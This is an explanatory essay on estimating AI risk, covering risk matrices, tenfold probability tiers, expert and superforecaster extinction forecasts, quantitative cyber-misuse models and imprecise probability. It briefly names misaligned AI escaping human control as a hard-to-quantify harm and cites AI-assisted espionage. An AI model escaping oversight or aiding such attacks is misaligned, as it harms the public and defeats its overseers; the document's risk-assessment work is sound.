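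The reason is partly geometric, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. On a graph of probability against severity, risks with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a rarer event has to be more severe to match a more common one. The cells of a risk matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, which can't follow that curve.

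Cox proposed three modest conditions for a risk matrix. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A small increase in probability and severity should never turn green directly into red. Equal risks should have the same color as far as the grid allows. Only one three-color pattern for a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest is yellow.

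Even that matrix can rank risks wrongly. If probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds, a 30 percent chance of the worst possible outcome is green, with an expected harm of 0.30, while a 40 percent chance of a harm of size 0.4 is yellow, with an expected harm of only 0.16. The lowest probability row has to be green regardless of severity. Nearly all catastrophes belong in that row, so such a matrix is a poor tool for sorting them.

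Matrices do worst when severe events are rarer than mild ones. Take a two-by-two matrix divided at 0.5, and suppose that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.10 is "medium" because its severity is high, but its expected harm is 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.40 and a frequency of 0.35 is "low", but its expected harm is 0.14, more than twice as large. Under this assumption, every "low" hazard has a higher expected harm than every "medium" one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. AI risks probably follow this pattern, since minor incidents are far more common than disasters.

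Tiers with no upper limit cause another kind of error. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leaks an ounce five times an hour, and the other leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency level, so the leak with the larger spills gets the higher rating, although the other loses 52.5 pounds a week. Severity tiers have the same problem. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, describes an oil-industry matrix in which any loss above $20 million is "catastrophic". A $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's from its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, would get the same severity score as a loss nearly 2,500 times smaller.

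Cox also argues that the categories aren't enough for an organization to decide how to spend its money effectively. A matrix leaves out two terms in the break-even formula, the price of a precaution and the share of the risk it removes. A medium risk with a cheap remedy may deserve money before a high risk with an expensive one.

### Replies to Cox

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections and contaminants that can pass through donated blood, using Canadian data. The more severe hazards were much rarer (the correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81), a pattern that should make a risk matrix least reliable. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risks, but the matrix never put a real hazard in a higher category than a riskier one. The researchers produced that error only by generating artificial hazards. They concluded that organizations should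 use matrices to aid discussion but not to make the decision.

The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices on similar grounds. He says they keep a workshop on track and produce timely results, and that the argument about where to put a risk can be more useful than the rating. Talbot also objects that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from the information people put into it doesn't show how it performs in real use. Cox, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), allows that matrices can be "very useful" when the more severe risks are also the more likely ones.

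According to JPT, Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. They also showed that slightly moving the category boundaries can greatly change the order of priorities. Scarce data doesn't justify using matrices any more than it justifies using undefined words because, as Wall points out, choosing a cell also requires a judgment of likelihood. Good discussion is a benefit of using matrices, but participants could have the same discussion while writing down numbers.

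Better design can fix some of the errors. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, consider a weather service that warns of moderate rain once its probability reaches 10 percent. If a forecast gives 9 percent each to moderate, severe and extreme rain, the service issues no warning. If another gives 11 percent to moderate rain and zero to the rest, it issues one, even though the first forecast puts the chance of at least moderate rain at 27 percent. The service can fix this by defining the levels as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse" and asking for a probability for each. California's AI law already defines severity this way, since its category of "more than 50 deaths" has no upper limit.

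Vatanpour and colleagues mention another repair, Levine's proposal to space both scales logarithmically. The curves of equal risk then become straight diagonal lines. If every level is ten times the one below it, all the cells on a diagonal cover the same hundredfold range of expected harm. Two risks on neighboring diagonals can still be in the wrong order, but by at most a factor of ten, and risks two or more diagonals apart are always in the right order.

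### The practical case for tiers

The best argument for tiers is that developers and regulators have only a few actions to choose from. Koessler and colleagues think that the risks from advanced AI could largely stem from a small number of high-stakes decisions about development and deployment. Suppose a developer can release a model as it is, add the $100 million safeguard, or cancel the release, which removes all the risk but costs $5 billion. Releasing the model as it is has the lowest expected cost if the probability of harm is below 1 in 9,000. Canceling does only if the probability is above 4.9 percent, where the expected harm from the tenth of the risk that the safeguard leaves is greater than the extra cost of canceling. The safeguard is best in between. The highest probability in this middle tier is more than 400 times the lowest, but the developer would lose nothing by using the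 tier instead of a finer probability.

Tiers also save time. To estimate earthquake losses properly, Wall would bring in cost analysts, actuaries, engineers and people who can build simulations. A company that has just discovered a dangerous capability may have to act within days, and it only needs to know which side of a threshold the risk is on.

People who disagree about numbers can often agree on a tier. If one reviewer puts the risk at 1 in 800 and another at 1 in 5,000, both should want the safeguard, so they don't need to settle the difference. Their agreement is less superficial than agreement on an undefined word, because both know what they are agreeing to do. This works only if the tier's boundaries are set where the best action changes.

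Tiers also discourage disputes over small differences in probability, although some of these disputes move to the boundaries between tiers. Carmakers rate hazards on a scale of safety levels, and Krisper notes that lowering a borderline hazard from level D to level C can halve the product's development effort. An engineer under pressure therefore has a strong reason to dispute a rating near a boundary, but none to dispute one in the middle of a level. A single numerical threshold creates the same temptation, so this is an argument for having few boundaries and requiring written justification for ratings near them.

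### How many tiers, and how to space them

A few tiers are enough when one decision maker has a short list of actions, knows roughly where the break-even points are, and won't need to add or multiply the estimate later. Three tiers can hold all the information needed to choose among three actions. Organizations often set the tier boundaries without calculating the break-even points. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, many medical guidelines treat a risk of a recurrent blood clot above 30 percent over five years as high, 15 percent as intermediate and 3 percent or less as low, but it isn't clear how anyone arrived at those figures.

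Published assessments need finer estimates because their readers make different decisions. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, gives 1 to 20 percent as an example of typical break-even probabilities for severe weather. One yes-or-no warning can't suit users at both ends of that range. Keith and Mason found that airport forecasts lose considerable economic value when forecasters give a yes or no instead of a probability. An insurer, a regulator and a hospital might likewise read the same report on an AI model, each with different precautions available. Even a single reader's break-even point can fall tenfold if a safeguard becomes ten times cheaper.

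For rare harms, this favors tiers spaced by factors of ten. Safeguards that remove 90 percent of the risk of a $1 trillion loss have the following break-even points:

| Cost of the safeguard | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 90,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 9,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 900 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 90 |

Seven equal bins would put all four in the lowest one. Equal bins suit forecasts scored on squared errors, but the loss from a wrong decision depends on the ratio between the risk and the break-even point. Tenfold tiers limit the error in that ratio, because a reader who takes the middle of the tier, about 3.2 times its lower edge, is off by at most a factor of 3.2. Wrongly skipping a precaution then forgoes an expected net benefit of at most about 2.2 times its price, and wrongly buying one wastes at most about two thirds of its price. With the tier from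 1 in a million to 1 in 100, a reader who did the same could forgo 89 times the safeguard's price.

Some defense organizations already use tiers like these. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example likelihood band of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year at one site. Slides from NDIA, a US defense industry association, show that most levels in the American military standard span a factor of ten. But the "remote" level runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, so it includes the break-even points of both the $10 million and the $100 million safeguards. The standard's 2012 edition keeps these values as an example, and NDIA reports that the edition's notes describe quantitative data as generally preferable to qualitative analysis.

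Five tenfold tiers cover everything from 1 in a million to 1 in 10. Adding one at each end makes seven levels, no more than the number of probability terms US intelligence analysts already use. Leaving the bottom level without a lower limit matters little when the worst loss is $1 trillion, because even a perfect safeguard against a risk below 1 in a million is worth less than $1 million. For a harm a thousand times larger, the scale would need three more levels at the bottom.

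## How finely rare AI harms can be estimated

Tenfold tiers help only if assessors can tell which tier a risk belongs in, and for the worst harms they often can't. Informed people differ by a factor of more than 100 in their estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Estimates for epidemics and cyberattacks are somewhat better founded, mainly because people can compare the risk with AI to the risk without it.

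### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a four-month tournament in 2022 for superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The median expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median was about 2 percent among superforecasters and about 12 percent among experts.

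In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics to find out why people disagreed so much. After two months, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much toward the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

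The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the 167-fold gap between their estimates exaggerates the spread among informed people in general. But it shows that weeks of discussion may not produce a number both sides accept. Averaging doesn't produce one either. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, which averages on a scale of powers of ten, is about 1.5 percent. Anyone who reports a single "expert view" has to choose between such methods, and the choice can greatly change the figure.

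The format of the question can matter even more than who answers it. In surveys of the American public connected with the tournament, people who answered in percentages gave a median of about 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. When people answered in odds, after seeing the odds of some familiar rare events, the median was about 1 in 30 million, roughly 600,000 times lower. Someone who thinks "almost certainly not" may write 1 or 2 percent because those are the smallest whole percentages above zero, whereas odds make it easy to express much smaller probabilities. The examples probably lowered the answers too. Experienced forecasters should be less affected, but a survey of lay people can't estimate this risk to within even several powers of ten.

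### The 2026 estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round that asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050.

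Together, these two figures imply a nearly constant risk of a little under 0.1 percent a year, although AI will presumably be far more capable in the 2040s than it is now. The experts may expect better safeguards to offset the added risk. Or they may have written 0.3 and 2 percent to mean "very small" and "small", in which case the numbers contain little more information than the words.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts made by AI. Several leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with a short rationale every week (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050.

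These forecasts are compatible with the expert panel's, but this is weak confirmation because models that search the web can access published human forecasts. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), how far that success carries over to less traditional questions is an open problem.

Harford sees an advantage in the fact that the AI models also forecast smaller disasters, starting at a billion pounds in losses or a thousand deaths. People can observe whether these happen, and they might tell us something about larger ones. The difficulty is how far anyone would have to extrapolate. Suppose the frequency of disasters falls with their size according to a power law, so that the chance of exceeding a death toll x is proportional to

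x^(−α).

A disaster that kills 800 million people is 800,000 times as large as one that kills a thousand. It is about 900 times as rare if α is 0.5, and 800,000 times as rare if α is 1. Data from a few small disasters wouldn't be enough to tell these cases apart. AI might also kill large numbers of people in ways that have nothing to do with small accidents.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI progress against what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk less weight than their general record would suggest. It only modestly supports the experts' higher estimates, because people who correctly predict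 how fast AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will cause extinction.

### The dispute over "more than 10 percent"

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

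That is at least 1 percent a year, more than ten times the rate implied by the expert panel, and for a worse outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports a similar estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. He put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. According to Harford, Hinton also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

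Critics objected more to the stated probability than to the worry behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, and that Hubinger has neither in the sense most people would assume. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. During the COVID pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly argues that "10%" sounds scientific and gives the claim unearned authority.

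Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that the public assumes an expert's probability comes from a well-understood procedure, because most probabilities people come across, such as rain forecasts and surgical risks, do. A client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser who gave a 0.05 percent chance of ruin had simply guessed. The public therefore doesn't share the view behind the usual reply, that a probability only reports how strongly someone believes something, although Valentine accepts that many people in Silicon Valley use probabilities this way.

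Valentine suggests giving the number only after saying that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about background assumptions. But Valentine admits that journalists and other users will quote the number without these caveats.

A better reply to the critics is that a warning in words rests on the same kind of judgment as a numerical estimate. Gold's phrase "serious risks" would describe Hubinger's estimate and one of 0.1 percent equally well. The lack of a track record is also an equally strong reason to doubt confident claims that extinction is very unlikely.

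Hubinger's figure was less precise than the critics imply, since "more than 10 percent" covers everything from just over 10 percent to near certainty. The lower limit needs defending because it excludes the expert panel's estimate and nearly all the skeptics' estimates in the 2023 study. His short post gave no evidence strong enough to justify excluding them. "I can't rule out 10 percent" would have been much easier to support.

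The event and deadline also changed as people repeated the figures. Shendruk gives the deadline for Hubinger's estimate as 2030, although Hubinger said "within the next decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would be only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post describes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a 25 percent chance of human extinction. Axios reports it as a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction.

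More fundamentally, Harford doubts whether such numbers would help even if they were accurate. He retells Kees van der Heijden's story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast demand for computing power but did not consider what kind of machine would supply it. Likewise, someone who knew the exact chance of extinction still wouldn't know whether to spend money on protecting model weights, screening DNA orders or monitoring training runs. To decide, they would need estimates for particular ways AI could cause harm.

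### Epidemics

One of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), asked superforecasters and specialists in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4 percent if governments also required screening of synthetic DNA orders and developers protected their models better.

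Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but testing connected with the study found that a model had already done so in 2025. An unconditional forecast of the risk in 2026 would have been badly out of date before publication. The conditional forecast was still usable because it didn't depend on guessing when the capability would arrive.

Superforecasters and specialists also disagree less about biological and cyber risks from AI than about extinction. In *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute's chief executive describes the two groups as "relatively aligned" so far on these risks.

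Estimates that agree can still be wrong, and history provides only a loose check on them. If the risk is 0.3 percent a year, the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic is 86 percent. If it is 1.5 percent, the chance is 47 percent. Fifty years without one would slightly favor the lower figure but would be unsurprising under either. It would be strong evidence only against much higher rates, such as 10 percent a year, which would give a chance of about 0.5 percent. The number of such epidemics so far is also unclear, because scientists still dispute the origins of COVID-19 and of the 1977 flu.

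The fivefold increase is probably better supported than either annual figure. A specialist who doesn't know how many people want to start an epidemic can still judge what share of them would fail for lack of laboratory skill, and how much a good AI tutor would help them.

### How a quantitative risk model works

Researchers at SaferAI have turned this kind of comparison into a formal method. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains the motivation: developers often stop at scores on capability tests, which are only inputs to a risk estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for getting from those scores to an estimate of harm.

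The modelers first choose a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, standard lists of each give 560 combinations, so the modelers keep a small set that is realistic, historically common and likely to be affected by AI. One example is a criminal group that breaks into small companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom.

They then split the scenario into factors that specialists can estimate. For cyberattacks, the expected annual loss is

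number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The third step is to estimate each factor as it would be without AI, using police and industry statistics, past cases and a specialist's review. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The baseline loss is then $20 million a year.

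Fourth, the modelers pick indicators of AI ability. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Murray and colleagues also considered experiments that measure how much AI helps people with a task, but these are expensive and quickly go out of date.

Fifth, specialists estimate what each factor would become if attackers had an AI model that could solve every test up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Superforecasters then lead a group discussion of the answers, and the specialists answer again. This is a form of expert elicitation, and one scenario can take a month of part-time work.

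If the specialists in the ransomware example thought AI would raise the four factors to 120 groups, 30 attempts, 8 percent and $250,000, they would estimate the expected loss at $72 million. That is 3.6 times the baseline, although no single factor would rise by more than 60 percent.

The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect which others. The chance that an attack succeeds, for instance, depends on a chain of nodes for steps such as getting into the target's computer network and running malicious code. The chance given for each step assumes that the previous one worked. If an attack has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, the whole attack has a 33 percent chance. If AI raised the chance for each step to 90 percent, the overall chance would rise to 59 percent.

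A computer then runs the network many times. In each run it picks one specialist at random, draws a value for every factor from the distributions fitted to that person's answers, and calculates the loss. Each run uses only one specialist because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest. Together, the runs give a distribution of possible losses.

### What the cyber models found

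Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They estimated that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine, with the largest increase in phishing, and that AI able to solve all the tests would increase losses considerably more. The most important of the four factors varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

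Nine human specialists made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also used the same model's score on hacking puzzles to represent the best AI of the time, so the model was in effect estimating how much it would help criminals.

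In the ransomware scenario, the AI estimates of probabilities, such as the chance of getting past a defense, were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. The AI estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger, by a factor that could exceed ten.

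It is unclear whether the humans or the AI estimators were closer to the truth. The humans disagreed widely about quantities, especially for more capable AI. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. The AI estimators agreed more, but that may only be because one model played all five characters. They also sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve harder tests would be less useful to criminals, which makes little sense because it could solve all the easier ones too.

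The human estimates were also so skewed that the average increase lay above the middle half of the distribution. A minority of very high values therefore accounted for much of the expected loss. In such a case, readers who see only the average will think the typical estimate is higher than it is, and those who see only the middle of the distribution will miss most of the expected harm.

The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the risk were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI estimators' explanation was that current tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the reduction came from the shape of the estimates. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the researchers calculated the average from a low value a, a most likely value m and a high value b:

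average = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose the baseline has a low value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a high value of 30. The average is 6.5. If an estimator keeps the low and most likely values but gives a high value of only 5, the average falls to about 2.3, which cuts the calculated risk by almost two thirds. Murray and colleagues found that the AI estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

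Events soon cast doubt on the espionage result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic investigation, published in November 2025, into a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. One campaign doesn't prove that total losses from espionage rose, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mostly hinders such attackers.

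Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume in their models that attackers can get around every safeguard on the AI and that defenders don't add new defenses in response. The models also describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, not the chance of an exceptionally bad year. Even a perfect version therefore wouldn't give the probability that a single attack blacks out a country, an outcome closer to what safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

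### A network that learns from evidence

Jackson and colleagues also want to use Bayesian networks for cyber risk, but they focus on deciding when a model has become too dangerous. A developer could use a network to combine capability tests with reports of real attacks and security experts' attempts to misuse the model, then update the risk estimate as new evidence arrives. They illustrate this with phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold.

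A small example shows what updating adds. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model would substantially help people who send phishing emails. A test detects such help 80 percent of the time when it is real, and gives a false alarm 30 percent of the time when it isn't. If the test comes back positive, the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40 percent.

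If the false alarm rate were 10 percent, the answer would be 67 percent. The calculation is exact, but the false alarm rate may be a guess, because it is hard to run a test on many models whose real effect on crime is already known. A network makes such guesses visible and combines them consistently, but it can't make them more accurate.

Models of cyber risk can be checked against actual losses, which isn't possible for models of extinction. If a model predicted that AI would increase losses tenfold and annual losses barely changed, Murray and colleagues would treat that as a reason to review the model's estimates.

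### How insurers price terrorism

Insurers price harms that are rare, deliberate and hard to predict, such as terrorism, which Daniel Carpenter has compared with AI risk. After September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism in the United States. In 2002, Congress passed a law under which the federal government shares very large losses, and insurers started selling the coverage again.

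The models behind their prices resemble SaferAI's. Engineers can calculate fairly well what a truck bomb of a given size would do to a given building. Terrorism specialists can judge which cities and buildings are the most attractive targets. The number of attacks to expect next year is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the plans of a few people who are trying to stay hidden and will switch targets when a defense improves.

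Terrorism insurance suggests that rough numbers can be useful. An insurer can charge more for an office next to a famous landmark than for one in a small town, even if its estimate of the national attack rate is wrong by a factor of five. But a price doesn't show that anyone knows the probability of an attack. Insurers add a margin for uncertainty, limit how much they cover in any one district, and can change their prices every year, and the government takes on part of the worst losses.

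An AI developer has fewer ways than an insurer to limit the damage from a mistake. It can restrict access to a model or withdraw it, but it can't take back weights it has released. An insurer can cap its payout with a policy limit, but nobody can cap the losses from an epidemic that way. An estimate precise enough for setting a premium may therefore be too rough for deciding whether to release a model.

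### Ratios, levels and types of harm

The insurers' experience fits the rest of the evidence, in which comparisons are more reliable than absolute levels. An error in the baseline cancels out of a ratio if it changes both sides by the same factor. In the ransomware example, if there were initially 1,000 criminal groups instead of 100, and AI increased their number by the same 20 percent, the loss would rise from $200 million to $720 million. Both original estimates would be too low by a factor of ten, but the ratio between them would still be 3.6.

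An estimate of the absolute level of risk, by contrast, includes the error in every factor. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, their product is typically off by a factor of about nine when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 81 when they are all in the same direction.

Estimates of ratios can be imprecise too. Human and AI estimates of the proportional increase in ransomware losses differed by as much as a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues think their results may help with rankings and priorities, but most of the rankings compare scenarios that only the AI estimated. Their finding that several factors contribute to the increase is probably more reliable, because it doesn't depend on exactly how much each one contributes.

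The most useful comparison for epidemics and cyberattacks is the ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it. This ratio can't be estimated for misaligned AI escaping human control, the harm people disagree about most, because that risk doesn't exist without AI. Someone could still compare the risk from two models, or from the same model with and without a safeguard.

How finely anyone should state a probability therefore depends on the harm:

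| Type of harm | Main evidence | Precision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Success of one step in a common cyberattack | Records of attacks, and close agreement between human and AI estimators | Percentages, to the nearest five or ten points |
| Annual losses from a common type of AI-assisted attack | Records of losses, and expert estimates of AI's effect | A factor of ten at best |
| An epidemic started with AI's help that kills over 100,000 people | Expert judgment, and loose upper limits from history | About a factor of ten, and perhaps somewhat better for the increase due to AI |
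| Extinction, or the death of a tenth of humanity, caused by AI | Judgment alone | Less than a factor of ten, with defensible estimates spread over a factor of 100 or more |

These are judgments. The estimates in the second row could improve quickly because companies and police forces record cyberattacks every year, so modelers can check their estimates against what happened and correct them. The estimates in the last row are unlikely to improve much before the outcome is known.

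An estimate uncertain by a factor of 100 can still be precise enough for some decisions. The skeptics' 0.12 percent is about 1 in 830, well above the 1-in-9,000 break-even point of the $100 million safeguard against a $1 trillion loss. Their figure covers all AI until 2100 rather than a single release, but a safeguard that every developer adopted would have the same scope. The two groups could therefore agree to buy it without settling their 167-fold disagreement. They would have much more trouble agreeing on whether to stop building more capable models, because stopping costs far more and its break-even point may well lie between their estimates.

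## The case for ranges instead of single probabilities

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study ended up with estimates of 20 and 0.12 percent for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. One option is to keep the whole range, since averaging the two hides the disagreement and calling the risk "low" leaves out the numbers. Some philosophers and statisticians think that even a single person with unlimited time and computing power should sometimes believe a range of probabilities, because the evidence supports nothing narrower.

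This view is called imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* begins with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that not every probability has a numerical value. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley later developed much of the theory.

### Sets of probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a belief of this kind to a committee. Each member gives one exact probability to every event and obeys the usual rules of arithmetic, but the members differ. Together their opinions form a set of probability functions. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. The two are linked by

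upper probability of X = 1 − lower probability of not-X.

If the probability of a catastrophe is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the probability of no catastrophe is between 99 and 99.999 percent.

Walley explained lower and upper probabilities through betting. The lower probability is the most you would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least you would sell one for. Between those prices, you would neither buy nor sell. Someone with a single probability of 10 percent has no such gap and would buy at 9 cents and sell at 11.

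When evidence comes in, each committee member updates their probability as usual, and the new range runs from the lowest updated probability to the highest.

Ranges can also follow from exact numbers. Suppose two safeguards on an AI model each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 percent of the time. But if nobody knows how the failures are related, all that follows is

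max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ chance that both fail ≤ min(p, q),

where p and q are the two failure rates. The answer is anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, and choosing 1 percent means assuming independence without evidence for it.

A set of probabilities can also preserve agreement among experts that averaging may destroy. Suppose two experts are sure that two safeguards fail independently, but one thinks each fails 1 percent of the time and the other thinks 20 percent. Their probabilities that both safeguards fail are 0.01 percent and 4 percent, which average about 2 percent. If a company instead averages the experts' failure rates for each safeguard, it gets 10.5 percent, and independence then implies a 1.1 percent chance that both fail. The company can't use both the 10.5 percent and 2 percent averages without giving up the independence that the experts agreed on.

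### The argument from evidence

The main argument for imprecise probability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A belief should be no more specific than the evidence for it.
2. Some evidence does not single out one probability.
3. Given such evidence, a belief should not be a single probability.

Elga (2010) rejects the conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives an example that supports the second premise. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to exploit, so 18, 54 and 91 percent all seem arbitrary as the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that imprecise beliefs "are the proper response to unspecific evidence", and Walley, who regarded a lack of evidence as the most important source of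 imprecision.

This claim is easy to confuse with the more modest one that people may have an exact degree of belief but be unable to report it exactly, just as a bathroom scale may show weight only to the nearest kilogram. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, accepts that this happens but insists that there is another case, in which someone examines the evidence clearly and concludes that any one number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Training and careful questioning can help a risk team report beliefs it already has, but if the evidence is too thin, only more evidence will help.

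Defenders of single probabilities usually dispute the first premise. They can reply that a degree of belief is a guide to action, and people have to act on something. A person can use 10 percent without claiming that the evidence rules out 11.

Someone who uses single probabilities gives heads 50 percent for both an ordinary coin and a bent coin whose bend could be anything. Someone who uses ranges gives 50 percent for the ordinary coin and 0 to 100 percent for the bent one. The first person can correctly answer that new evidence would move their estimate for the bent coin much further than their estimate for the ordinary one. But many people prefer to bet on the ordinary coin, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a difference in how far the estimates would move doesn't justify that preference.

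The 50 percent for the bent coin also depends on a symmetry between heads and tails that AI risks lack. Suppose a developer knows only that a release has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster. If every probability in that range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 200. But the developer could also describe the range as one disaster in every N releases, with N between 100 and 100,000. If every N is equally likely, the average probability is about 1 in 14,500. The developer is equally ignorant in both cases, but the two averages fall on opposite sides of the 1-in-9,000 break-even probability of the $100 million safeguard. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, uses a problem of this type to argue that a single probability can't express suspended judgment. With a range that includes both averages, the developer doesn't have to choose between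 them.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a problem in which preferring known odds directly conflicts with using single probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose first between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 |
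| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 to $67 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33 to $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | $67 |

Many people choose I and IV, but no single set of probabilities for the three colors makes both choices best. I is better than II only if red is more likely than black. But IV is better than III only if black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, which means black is more likely than red.

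The choices make sense if the probability of black is given as a range from 0 to two thirds. Bets I and IV have known expected payoffs, each higher than the worst expected payoff of the other bet in its pair. Levi defends the same choices differently. In each pair, either bet has the higher expected value under some permissible probability, so expected value doesn't settle the choice, and people may then choose the safer bet.

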